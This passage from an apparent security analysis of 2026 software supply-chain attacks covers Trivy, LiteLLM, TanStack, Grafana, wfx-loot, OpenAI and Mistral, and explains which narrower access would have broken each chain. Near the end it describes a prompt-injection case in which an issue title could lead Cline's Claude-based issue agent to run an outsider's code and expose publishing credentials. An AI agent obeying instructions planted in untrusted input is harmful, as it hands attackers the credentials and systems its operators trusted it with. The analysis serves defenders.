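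The false checkout action downloaded the malicious source code only during the build, and Trivy's main branch stayed clean. Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, compiled 0.69.4 from Trivy's repository, so it distributed a clean program under the same version number. Boost Security first reported that Homebrew's copy was malicious, then corrected its report. Homebrew in effect did the kind of independent rebuild that might have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but nobody seems to have been comparing the two programs.

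GitHub also offers immutable releases, a setting that locks a published release and its tag. The maintainers turned it on for trivy-action on 4 March, before releasing version 0.35.0, and credit it with protecting that version's tag, the only one the attackers did not redirect. Aqua's post repeats this explanation but also gives one from Socket, that 0.35.0 already pointed to the commit the attackers were using as their starting point, so redirecting it might have drawn attention. Either or both explanations may be right. Afterwards, the maintainers could not recreate the redirected tags under the same names, because GitHub treated those tags as immutable releases.

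Pins eventually have to be updated, and an update made during an attack may select the malicious version. Waiting a few days before each update would have avoided both attacks, since the malicious tags were in place for less than a day. An organisation can also limit which actions its projects may use. The Apache Software Foundation tightened its limits after the Trivy attack, according to its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026). None of these measures reduces what an action can read once it runs.

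### LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets programs call more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, which passes requests to models. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials.

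LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC and reports that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their version. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it pinned the versions of its components.

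Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame the compromised Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three contributing causes:

- All the steps of the pipeline, which ran on CircleCI, shared one environment.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries.
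- LiteLLM had not pinned the version of Trivy.

On this account, the malicious scanner read the publishing credentials, and the attackers later used them to upload packages directly to PyPI without needing LiteLLM's release pipeline.

The exact route is less certain than this account suggests. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs of the scanning job from 19 to 24 March and found that every sampled run had installed the clean Trivy 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action either. The malicious scanner may have run in another job or on a developer's computer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on a GitHub Actions runner, which is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's description of a CircleCI pipeline. In its first notice, LiteLLM also said the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

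The scanning job's excess rights are much clearer. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the job could read, including PyPI credentials, production database addresses and keys for dozens of AI services. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the published list also contains ordinary settings such as port numbers. A vulnerability scanner needs access to the software it is scanning and perhaps a password to download a private image, but it does not need to publish anything.

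If the theft happened in that job, running the scan in a separate job without the publishing credentials would have prevented it, but this would have made no difference if the theft happened on a developer's computer. Trusted publishing would have helped in either case by leaving no long-lived PyPI token to steal.

Estimates of the damage vary as widely as they did for tj-actions. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cites an August estimate that the two versions exposed about 434,000 pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations. This estimate covers where the malicious code could have run or reached, and doesn't show that all those organisations lost credentials. Hartman (2026), who tracked the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, calls the AI company Mercor the first confirmed victim to come forward.

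### The European Commission's AWS key

The European Commission was a victim of the Trivy attack itself, not of the malicious LiteLLM packages. It received a compromised version of Trivy through normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions. CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers obtained an AWS key this way on 19 March. It bases this on the timing, the kind of credentials stolen and the Commission's use of the malicious version.

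The stolen key carried management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission. The attackers used it to search for more secrets and to create a second key for an existing user, to help them avoid detection. Cancelling the stolen key would not have cancelled the new one, so the right to create keys gave the attackers access that could outlast the key they started with.

The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and disabled the keys the next day. By then the attackers had copied data from the system behind the europa.eu websites. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published it, about 91.7 GB compressed. The data relates to up to 71 clients of the hosting service: 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It includes names, email addresses and at least 51,992 files connected with outgoing email.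 Most of those files are automatic notifications, but some may quote messages from members of the public.

CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had altered any website or moved into other AWS accounts, though the key's management rights might have let them into those accounts.

CERT-EU does not explain what the key was for or why Trivy could read it. A vulnerability scan should not need to create keys or manage other accounts, so the creation of the second key counts as *prevented*. The data theft is harder to judge. If Trivy did not need access to AWS, running the scan without a key would have prevented the theft too. If it needed a key to read the software it was scanning, a key limited to that software would still have protected the websites' databases. The theft would count as only *reduced* if the scan needed access to some of the stolen data. CERT-EU advises giving pipelines only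 the minimum cloud permissions and blocking sensitive actions with organisation-wide rules.

### Where narrower access would have broken the Trivy chain

LiteLLM and the Commission are separate branches of the same chain, as the last two rows show.

| Link | Right the attackers used | Did the task need it? | Narrower grant | What they could still have done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's pull request workflow | Reading the aqua-bot token | No | A job without secrets for outsiders' code | Falsify the job's result | Prevented |
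| Aqua's rotation | Reading new secrets with an old credential, if the maintainers are right | No | Credentials for single repositories | Steal one repository's new secrets | Reduced |
| trivy-action and setup-trivy | Redirecting tags in both repositories | Not from one shared token | A token for each repository, and locked releases | Publish a new malicious version in one repository | Reduced |
| LiteLLM's scanning job | Reading the PyPI credentials | No | A job without them | Read the code and falsify the scan | Prevented, if the theft happened there |
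| The Commission's scan | Using an AWS key with management rights | Almost certainly not | No key, or one limited to what Trivy scanned | Read what Trivy scanned | Prevented or reduced |

If the maintainers are right that the March attack continued the February one, narrower access would have stopped both at the first step, the workflow that gave outsiders' code access to the aqua-bot token. If the attackers returned with a credential from somewhere else, only narrower access at the later steps would have helped against the March attack.

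At the third link, splitting the shared token would have limited the damage even if the attackers had still got in. With access to setup-trivy alone, they could have reached workflows that fetched it by a movable tag, but they could not have redirected trivy-action's tags or started Trivy's release pipeline. The Commission might then have received a clean scanner through its updates.

### LiteLLM's new pipeline and the October attack

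After the March attack, LiteLLM narrowed access in much the way outlined in the table. Dholakia and Jaff described a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments and to replace the long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. By 30 March, the company had released a clean version through a rebuilt pipeline with separate environments.

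LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October 2026 that pipeline built, signed and released the malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit the malicious release and to approve it. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) adds that they pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository and that the release was available for about two hours.

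The separate environments worked as LiteLLM intended, since a malicious scanner in a job without publishing credentials could not have repeated the theft described in March. But isolating the security scan had no effect on the October release, because the attackers controlled the human side of the release process and the pipeline had to be able to publish whatever that process approved.

Requiring the approver to confirm the release with a second factor at that moment, as npm's staged publishing does, might have stopped it, because a stolen GitHub token alone would not have been enough. In November, LiteLLM replaced the stored key it used to sign releases with temporary ones. An intruder can no longer steal the signing key and use it later, but a malicious release that gets through the official pipeline will still carry a valid signature.

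## TanStack, Grafana and wfx-loot: the limits of short-lived credentials and rotation

TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications, released its packages through npm's trusted publishing, so its pipeline stored no npm token for an intruder to steal. On 11 May 2026, attackers used the pipeline itself to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

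The packages stole credentials from whoever installed them, and OpenAI and Grafana Labs were among the companies exposed. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. In November, a separate campaign called wfx-loot changed the rules for who can access a victim's cloud account, and replacing credentials does not undo that change.

### How an outsider's code got into TanStack's pipeline

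TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to three weaknesses and argues that the attackers needed all of them. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's security advisory, gives the same account: an outsider's code ran as if it belonged to the main repository and poisoned a cache that the release job also used, and code in the release job then obtained a job identity token.

The attackers got in through a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of TanStack's code. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, then fetched and built the outsider's code. The attackers forked TanStack's router repository and renamed the fork "configuration" so that it would not appear in searches of the fork list. They then opened a pull request, which they described as simplifying a build.

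GitHub can hold a first-time contributor's workflows until a maintainer approves them. TanStack's main test workflow used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so it was held and never approved. The size-measurement workflow started immediately because it used `pull_request_target`, which bypasses that approval. The attackers pushed their malicious commit at 11:11 UTC. Twenty minutes later they changed the pull request back to match TanStack's own code, closed it and deleted the branch, so a maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen a pull request that changed no files.

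### Why a read-only token did not protect the cache

Whoever wrote the size workflow had seen part of the danger. The job that built the outsider's code had read-only permissions, and a separate job posted the result as a comment. A note in the workflow file described the build job as untrusted.

But those permissions apply only to the repository token. The Actions cache uses a separate credential internal to the runner, and until June 2026 GitHub issued it with write access whatever event triggered the workflow. The workflow also shared its cache with the main branch, as all `pull_request_target` workflows did.

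When the size job finished, it saved 1.1 GB of downloaded packages to the cache, including the attackers' code. The attackers had worked out the name the release workflow would use to look up its packages, because that name depends only on a public file listing TanStack's dependencies. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. It found a cache entry with the right name and loaded it.

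TanStack's account, published on the day of the attack, lists as an open question whether the size workflow's setup step called the cache action. The name and time of the saved cache entry make it very likely that it did.

The case shows one difficulty in measuring excess rights. The size workflow, read alone, appeared to give its job only read access to code, but the job could also write to storage that the release job trusted. Finding the problem required looking at both workflows together. The security company Lupin & Holmes says in *TanStack Compromised* (2026) that its scanner flagged the whole chain on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, because a workflow that ran outsiders' code shared a cache with one that could publish. The company is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible, since both workflow files were public.

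TanStack could have used a narrower arrangement that was available at the time. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub keeps a pull request's cache separate from the main branch's, so a release never loads the pull request's cache. Measuring code size requires no secrets, so TanStack could have done it under that trigger and passed the result to the job that posted comments.

### A valid token for the wrong code

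TanStack's release workflow had permission to request a job identity token, as trusted publishing requires. The code from the poisoned cache ran while the workflow was building and testing. It read the token from the runner's memory with the same script attackers had used against tj-actions, then sent the malicious packages straight to npm.

TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. The first malicious packages reached npm at 19:20:39, eight seconds before GitHub recorded the run as a failure. Another merge had meanwhile started a second release run, which also failed. It loaded the same cache, and at 19:26 the attackers published a second malicious version of each package.

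npm had no reason to refuse. The token correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch, and npm's trust condition asks for nothing more. A rule admitting only the main branch would not have helped, since the job was running there. What the token leaves out is the step that is using it. TanStack put the problem well in its list of lessons: once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code path in the workflow can obtain a token that can publish.

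Trusted publishing limited the attack in two ways. The attackers could publish only while a release job was running, and they had no stolen npm token to use after TanStack emptied its caches. They also reached only 42 of TanStack's 295 packages. Well-known families such as TanStack Query and TanStack Table were unaffected, presumably because npm expects their releases to come from other repositories. A traditional npm token with rights over the whole organisation could have published all 295.

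### Why the malicious packages had valid provenance

*TanStack and the provenance gap* explains that TanStack's release workflow normally signs each package and attaches a provenance record. The workflow signs through Sigstore, an open-source service that issues a short-lived signing certificate to a job that presents its identity token. Code running in the job can request that certificate as easily as the real publishing step can.

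*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) says the resulting packages carried SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The attackers didn't need the signing key that this level protects, because they could get the platform to sign for them. The provenance accurately recorded that TanStack's pipeline had produced the packages on a real run from a clean commit.

A customer who checked the provenance would therefore have learned nothing useful. An independent rebuild with its own cache would have exposed the malicious versions, because they contained a 2.3 MB file that was not in TanStack's source. A customer could also have looked up the workflow run named in the provenance record and seen that it had failed, though few people installing a JavaScript library would think to do that.

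### Would a separate publishing job or an approval have helped?

The obvious remedy is to split the release workflow into a build job and a publishing job. Only the publishing job would be able to request an identity token, and it would run nothing from the cache. In this case it would not have started, because the tests had failed.

TanStack was lucky in this respect. A more careful attacker would have left the tests passing, and the publishing job would have uploaded whatever the build job passed to it. Preventing this also requires the build job to do without the shared cache and download every dependency again for each release. That takes some time, but a project releases far less often than it runs tests.

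Approval is less straightforward, because its value depends largely on what the person approves. If TanStack had required a reviewer before the release workflow started, the reviewer would have seen two ordinary fixes by known contributors and had no reason to object. With npm's staged publishing, a maintainer would have found 84 new versions waiting for approval after two failed runs, which would have been hard to miss. But npm introduced staged publishing the same month, so TanStack had little time, if any, to adopt it.

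| Change | Attack as it happened | Attack that leaves the tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure outsiders' code under the ordinary trigger | Prevented | Prevented |
| Keep the shared cache out of the whole release workflow | Prevented | Prevented |
| Publish from a separate job, but build with the shared cache | Prevented | Unaffected |
| Approve each run before it starts | Unaffected | Unaffected |
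| Approve each package on npm | Prevented, if the maintainer notices the failed runs | Prevented only if the maintainer finds the malicious file |

The second row covers only releases. Any other workflow on the main branch that loaded the cache would still have run the attackers' code, so its secrets would have been at risk.

### What TanStack and GitHub changed

An outside researcher published a detailed report about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases. Its maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. The rule protects users from maintainers who delete something they need, but here it left the malicious versions available until npm's staff removed them. TanStack says this added hours of delay.

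That evening TanStack emptied the caches of all its repositories, restructured the size workflow and pinned third-party actions to commits. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack later removed the risky trigger, turned off caching and stopped using text messages for two-factor authentication. It also considered restricting who could open pull requests, which would keep out some attackers, but an open-source project depends on contributions from people its maintainers have never met.

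GitHub's changes in June affected the first two weaknesses, but would have helped TanStack more with one than the other. The checkout action now blocks the method the size workflow used to fetch outsiders' code. Older workflows received this protection automatically if they used one of the action's major version tags, such as v6. TanStack's workflow specified version 6.0.2 exactly, so it would have kept fetching the code until somebody updated the file.

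The read-only cache would have protected TanStack immediately, because GitHub applies the limit when it issues the credential, regardless of which version the workflow specifies. If the cache had been read-only in May, the outsider's code could still have run, but it could not have reached the release job from there.

Neither change stops code from stealing an identity token if the code gets into the release job some other way, such as through a malicious dependency.

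### Grafana and the credential it missed

The malicious packages searched each machine for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. If the victim maintained packages, the malware added its code to them and republished them. Trackers had counted at least 169 affected packages on npm and PyPI by the next day, according to NewMaxx.

Grafana Labs was one of the earliest victims, and the malicious code reached it before any researcher could have raised the alarm. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the code ran on the company's self-hosted runners at 19:21 UTC, less than a minute and a half after the first package appeared on npm.

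Two of GitHub's later defaults address this kind of infection. The malware started during installation, when npm fetched an extra dependency from a Git address and that dependency ran a script. npm version 12 blocks both steps unless the user allows them. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it. GitHub describes the wait as applying to Dependabot's own proposals, so a pipeline that installs the newest version on every run needs its own delay.

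Grafana noticed the theft and replaced the credentials it believed were affected. The rest of the timeline, in UTC, is as follows:

- **14 May, 07:21:** An intruder made a first malicious commit as grafana-delivery-bot, a machine identity whose credential the malware had stolen.
- **14 May, 13:28:** The intruder began copying repositories.
- **15 May, 20:57:** An extortion group published its demand.
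- **16 May, 08:30:** Grafana's security team learned of the demand.
- **16 May, 19:33:** Grafana had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew to be affected.
- **17 May, 23:23:** It had done the same for the last credential that the intruder might have reached.

The stolen credential thus worked for about five days, and the intruder left it unused for the first two and a half. Grafana says the intruder copied all of its repositories. Most of its code is public, but the private repositories held internal tools, operational information, and the names and email addresses of business contacts. The company refused to pay.

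Grafana also says that the intruder did not alter its codebase, although the timeline includes malicious commits that the company reverted on 17 May. Both can be true if those commits only changed workflows, perhaps to collect more secrets. Mandiant, a security firm that Grafana hired, searched the company's logs and found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code delivered to users. This finding is narrower than Grafana's claim, but it covers the code that matters to customers.

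### Why rotation misses things

Rotation, the replacement of credentials, works only if the team has a complete list of what the intruder could have read. According to Grafana's review, the company's list looked complete based on the data available at the time.

The odds are poor even for a careful team. Suppose an intruder may have read 100 long-lived credentials, and the team has a 99 per cent chance of dealing correctly with each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them right is

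0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the team will miss at least one about 63 per cent of the time. If all but ten of the credentials expire by themselves within an hour, the chance of missing one falls to about 10 per cent. Short-lived credentials therefore make rotation more reliable, even though they did not stop the attack on TanStack.

Rotating credentials could also do damage in this attack. NewMaxx reports that the malware wiped files when a victim revoked a stolen token, so victims had reason to disconnect an infected machine before revoking any credentials.

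Narrower access would have limited the damage from the missed credential. A bot that delivers software needs access to the repositories it delivers, and perhaps permission to change some of them, but it is unlikely to need to read every repository a company owns. If the bot had had access to only a few, its credential would have exposed only those, so the theft counts as *reduced*. Grafana seems to have found similar excess elsewhere. It later audited 280 GitHub applications, cut back permissions and removed several applications.

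The timeline also mentions a group of secrets called "ci/common". The name suggests that many pipelines shared them, like the environment variables Codecov's customers defined once for a whole project. If so, malicious code in one pipeline could have taken credentials that only other pipelines used.

### The token broker and the new image store

Grafana froze all non-critical changes on 18 May. Eight days later it began lifting the freeze, but only for repositories that had passed a full review and switched to a token broker.

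A token broker is a service that holds a powerful credential so that pipelines don't have to. Typically, a job proves its identity to the broker, which checks a policy and returns a short-lived token for particular repositories. Jobs can get access to cloud accounts in a similar way, but here the access is to GitHub itself. Had such a broker been in place in May, the malware could have stolen only the access the infected job was entitled to, and the token would no longer have worked for the intruder on 14 May.

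The broker doesn't solve TanStack's problem, because malicious code in a running job can request a token just as the job can, and use it immediately. The broker also becomes an attractive target because it can issue tokens for every repository, so it needs its own protection. How narrowly it limits access depends on the policy people write for it.

Until 27 May, Grafana's pipelines pushed container images directly to Docker Hub. They now push them to Google's Artifact Registry. Grafana had established that the attack did not compromise its Docker Hub credentials, so the move was a precaution, and its review gives no reason for it. One likely benefit is that Google's registry accepts short-lived credentials. If a separate system now copies finished images to Docker Hub, an intruder in a build pipeline could also no longer replace a public image directly. But that system would still copy a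 malicious image that the pipeline had built in the normal way.

### wfx-loot

The wfx-loot campaign began on 10 November 2026 with credentials that attackers had already stolen from GitHub users. *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Aikido, the security firm that named the campaign, counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories that the attackers probed. The attackers' code ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, or about 3 per cent.

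To probe a repository, the attackers opened a pull request titled as notes on a dependency audit, which showed whether the stolen token could write to it. They then added a script of about 1,500 lines to a workflow or to package installation. After it ran, they reverted the change and deleted the run with its logs, usually within a minute. Zorz notes that often the only remaining trace is a missing number in the repository's list of runs. The figure of 1,835 is therefore a minimum, and it excludes private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

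The count of probed repositories shows how much access a personal token carries, but it is a poor measure of harm because nothing may have happened in the other 59,929. Each compromised account led to about 13 repositories on average. About one in six probes (10,431) went to repositories that the account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or a member of an organisation.

GitHub already had two controls that apply to such an attack. One is a set of rules on who may start workflows. GitHub points out that an administrator can use these rules to give someone write access without the right to run the pipeline. That could have protected some of the one in six repositories where the hijacked account did not belong to the owner. It could have done little for the rest, because an owner normally needs to run the pipeline.

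The other control looks better suited. Since July, GitHub (2026) has automatically held workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them from a logged-in browser session. An attacker with only a stolen token can't do this. At least 1,835 repositories still ran the script. The control may have stopped it in many others, but the attackers may equally have chosen not to continue after the probe, so the published counts don't measure how well the control works.

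The script also forged passing status checks, which some projects require before a change can enter a protected branch. A rule that requires another person's review is harder to satisfy with one stolen token.

### Trust conditions that survive rotation

Besides copying secrets, the script used any cloud credentials it found to make lasting changes in the victim's account. It created long-lived AWS keys, as the attackers did at the European Commission. It also rewrote the trust condition of an AWS role so that any AWS account could assume it, and added new trust entries to applications in Microsoft Azure.

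To see why rotation fails here, imagine a role called "deploy" that previously accepted only release jobs from one repository:

1. The script runs in a job whose cloud credentials include the right to edit access rules. It changes the role's trust condition to accept any AWS account.
2. The victim discovers the attack, replaces every secret and deletes the new AWS keys.
3. The intruder logs in to an AWS account of their own, with their own valid password, and asks for the "deploy" role.
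4. AWS checks the altered condition, finds that it is satisfied and issues fresh temporary credentials.

The intruder needs no stolen credentials for the last two steps, so the victim has none to revoke. The role's credentials may expire after an hour, but the intruder can request new ones indefinitely. AWS's safeguard against loose conditions for GitHub doesn't apply, because the altered condition admits AWS accounts rather than GitHub jobs.

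The Azure change is a little less dangerous. It makes Azure accept identity tokens from workflows in the compromised repository, so the intruder must still be able to run a workflow there. Removing the intruder's write access blocks that route, but if the change is left in place and the intruder gets back into the repository months later, they can use it to get into Azure again.

Victims therefore have to inspect the access rules, which is easier if they have kept an approved copy of each trust condition to compare with the one in use. An organisation that has only edited its conditions by hand in a web form may not know what they were before the attack.

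A deployment job uploads files and perhaps restarts a server. It has to use a role but doesn't need to decide who else may use that role, and AWS treats these as separate permissions. If the job can't edit trust conditions or create keys, malicious code in it can do harm only until the job's credentials expire or the victim cancels them. For ordinary build and release pipelines, the lasting changes therefore count as *prevented*. The attackers would still have stolen the secrets that the job needed.

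Some pipelines have a reason to hold these permissions. A team that sets up its cloud accounts automatically may have a pipeline that creates a role for each new service. The team can move this work to a separate pipeline that runs rarely, installs no outside packages and requires a person to approve each change. An organisation-wide rule can then block all other pipelines from editing trust conditions, even if somebody later gives a deployment job too much access by mistake.

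### GhostAction in October

A month before wfx-loot, attackers in another campaign, GhostAction, planted malicious workflows on GitHub. The two campaigns are easy to confuse because both used hijacked accounts to steal pipeline secrets. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reported on 9 October that the GhostAction attackers had started to search source code and its history, as well as pipelines, for cloud and AI credentials.

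The wave soon grew to more than 500 accounts, according to a later count by Socket cited in The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The GhostAction total covers repositories in which the attackers committed a workflow, while Aikido's total of 61,764 covers repositories that wfx-loot probed, so the two should not be added together or used to rank the campaigns.

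Aikido thinks that different attackers were probably responsible for the two campaigns, but it found that accounts GhostAction had hit were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. Some of their owners may have left stolen tokens active, or both groups may have obtained tokens from the same source. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers inserted their script into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. The owners of those repositories had not yet removed the files, let alone checked which credentials and trust conditions needed replacing.

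## Incidents in the pipelines of AI developers

AI developers publish ordinary software alongside their models, including desktop apps and the libraries customers use to call a model. Most of their publicly documented pipeline incidents in 2026 involved this software. OpenAI twice had to replace the keys that sign its apps. Attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's libraries. Someone also used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool whose pipeline had let an AI agent read messages from strangers.

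### OpenAI's signing certificate and the Axios package

On 31 March 2026, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript package. An intruder had tricked the package's maintainer into installing malware. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to a signing certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of its coding tool Codex.

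A developer signs an app with a private key, and the matching signing certificate identifies the developer. Apple notarizes the signed app by scanning it and recording that it approved the app. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that have not been notarized. Someone who stole both the key and the notarization material could have signed malware as OpenAI and tried to get it notarized.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done so. It hired a forensics firm, reviewed every notarization made with the certificate and checked its published apps for changes. It still treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 8 May.

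OpenAI stopped new notarizations under the old certificate and gave users about four weeks before revoking it, because immediate revocation might have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. Any malware signed with a stolen key during that time would have lacked notarization, so it could have run only if a user overrode the macOS warning.

### Why OpenAI thought theft unlikely

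OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job and how the job ordered its steps. It also cited "other mitigating factors" without naming them. Presumably the job installed its packages before it loaded the certificate. In that case, malware that searched the machine only during installation would not have found the certificate.

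How reassuring this is depends on where the certificate came from and whether the malware could have kept running in the background until the certificate arrived. OpenAI has published neither detail. If the certificate was an ordinary GitHub secret, the program running the job may have held it in memory from the start, and the tj-actions attackers found their victims' secrets in that program's memory. If a later step fetched the certificate from a separate store, it was not yet on the machine when the malware started.

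OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow called an action by a movable tag instead of a pinned commit, and it set no minimum release age for new packages. These faults help explain how the malicious code got in, but not why a workflow that downloaded outside packages could also use the signing certificate. Pinning the action might not have kept the code out, since a pin does not cover what the action downloads.

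### How a minimum release age works

A project usually accepts a range of versions of each library, and its package manager (the program that downloads libraries) picks the newest version in that range. A minimum release age makes the package manager ignore versions that came out too recently.

If the minimum release age is three days and version 1.14.1 of a library came out two hours ago, the package manager skips it and installs the newest version that is at least three days old, perhaps 1.14.0. It can install 1.14.1 once that version is three days old, unless the registry has removed it by then.

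Waiting protects a project only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. It would probably have worked against many of the attacks of 2026, since researchers or maintainers noticed the malicious packages within hours, but probably not against the Orion backdoor, which went undiscovered for about nine months. An attacker can also write malware that stays dormant for longer than most projects wait.

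If every project waited, fewer victims would be there to report malicious packages, though security firms' scanners would still examine new packages immediately. Waiting also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to exempt urgent ones.

### Signing keys in source repositories

Six weeks after the Axios incident, the malware from TanStack's packages reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed, without authorisation, a limited set of internal source repositories that the two employees could read, and stole some credentials from those repositories. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products, and the company lists its Android signing keys as affected.

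OpenAI does not say whether the signing keys were among the stolen credentials, though SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) refers to "stolen certificates". OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials and no malware signed with its certificates.

OpenAI's response was broader than in April. It replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code and began re-signing its apps on every platform. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything, but Mac users had to update again, this time by 12 June, five weeks after the previous deadline.

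After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum release age for new packages and software that checks their provenance. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not yet received them. The release age would have blocked TanStack's malicious packages, whereas the provenance check would not, because the packages had valid provenance. But a release age protects only the machines that have it, and a large company may take months to configure them all. Removing signing keys from the repositories would have protected the keys no matter which employee's device the malware reached.

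It is unclear whether the keys were files in the repositories or secrets attached to them. On GitHub the difference can be small, since anyone with write access to a repository can usually obtain its secrets.

### A separate signing job or a signing service

In March, the malicious code ran inside a workflow that needed the signing key to sign the finished app, but not to install Axios. In May, the malware used the employees' access to source code. The employees presumably needed to read the code, but most developers don't need the keys that sign releases.

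OpenAI could have kept Axios away from the key by signing the app in a separate job that installs nothing. This has the same limit as a separate publishing job, since the malware could still have altered the app before the signing job received it. A separate signing job would have made no difference in May, when the keys were in repositories that the employees could read.

A signing service holds the key, often in hardware that cannot export it. The build job sends the service the hash of the finished app, and the service returns a signature. Malicious code in an authorised job could still request a signature for its own program, but it couldn't steal the key.

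| Change | Axios, March | TanStack, May |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum release age on the machine | Prevented, if somebody finds the malware during the wait | Prevented, on the same condition |
| Signing job that installs no outside packages | Exposure of the key prevented, tampering before signing unaffected | Unaffected |
| Signing service that never releases the key | Theft of the key prevented, misuse during the job unaffected | Theft of the key prevented, misuse possible if a stolen credential can call the service |

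A signing service can also record every signature it issues, so after an attack the company can compare the record with its releases. If every signature belongs to a known release, the company can keep its certificate, because nobody can have a copy of the key. OpenAI could then probably have avoided both forced updates for its Mac users.

### Mistral's libraries

The TanStack malware also affected Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral (2026) reports that the attack led to malicious versions of its libraries being published to npm and PyPI on 11 and 12 May. Its investigation found that a developer's device was involved and that the company's infrastructure was not affected.

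The nine malicious npm versions, three for each of three packages, could not run their malicious code because they referred to a file that did not exist. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists them as available for just over three hours. The PyPI version, 2.4.6, did work, and started a background process that collected credentials when a program on a Linux machine loaded the library. That version was also online for about three hours, so a minimum release age of even one day would have kept it out.

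GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) records that version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or release workflow run in Mistral's repository, so the attackers probably uploaded it directly to PyPI with a stolen credential rather than through the release pipeline. Mistral has not identified the credential. If it was a PyPI token on the developer's device, narrower access would have prevented the upload, because a developer doesn't need one when a pipeline publishes the releases.

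Provenance would have been more useful here than at TanStack, because no run of the official pipeline had produced Mistral's PyPI package. A customer who required a valid provenance record would have rejected the package, but that requirement would have been reasonable only if Mistral's genuine releases carried such records.

### Cline's issue-reading agent

Developers use Cline in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analysed and responded to each new GitHub issue, such as a bug report. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on the runner.

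Cline's maintainers had limited the workflow's repository token to reading the repository and writing to issues. But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly test versions. An outsider could write an issue title that led the agent to run the outsider's code, which could then poison the cache and steal the nightly workflow's publishing credentials. Attackers used the same weakness against TanStack three months later.

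According to *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), a security researcher reported the problem on 1 January and got no substantive reply to the report or to several follow-ups. The researcher published the findings on 9 February, and within half an hour Cline had removed the workflow and begun replacing credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces that distribute its editor extension, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The day after publication, an anonymous sender told the researcher that they still had working Cline credentials. The researcher told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

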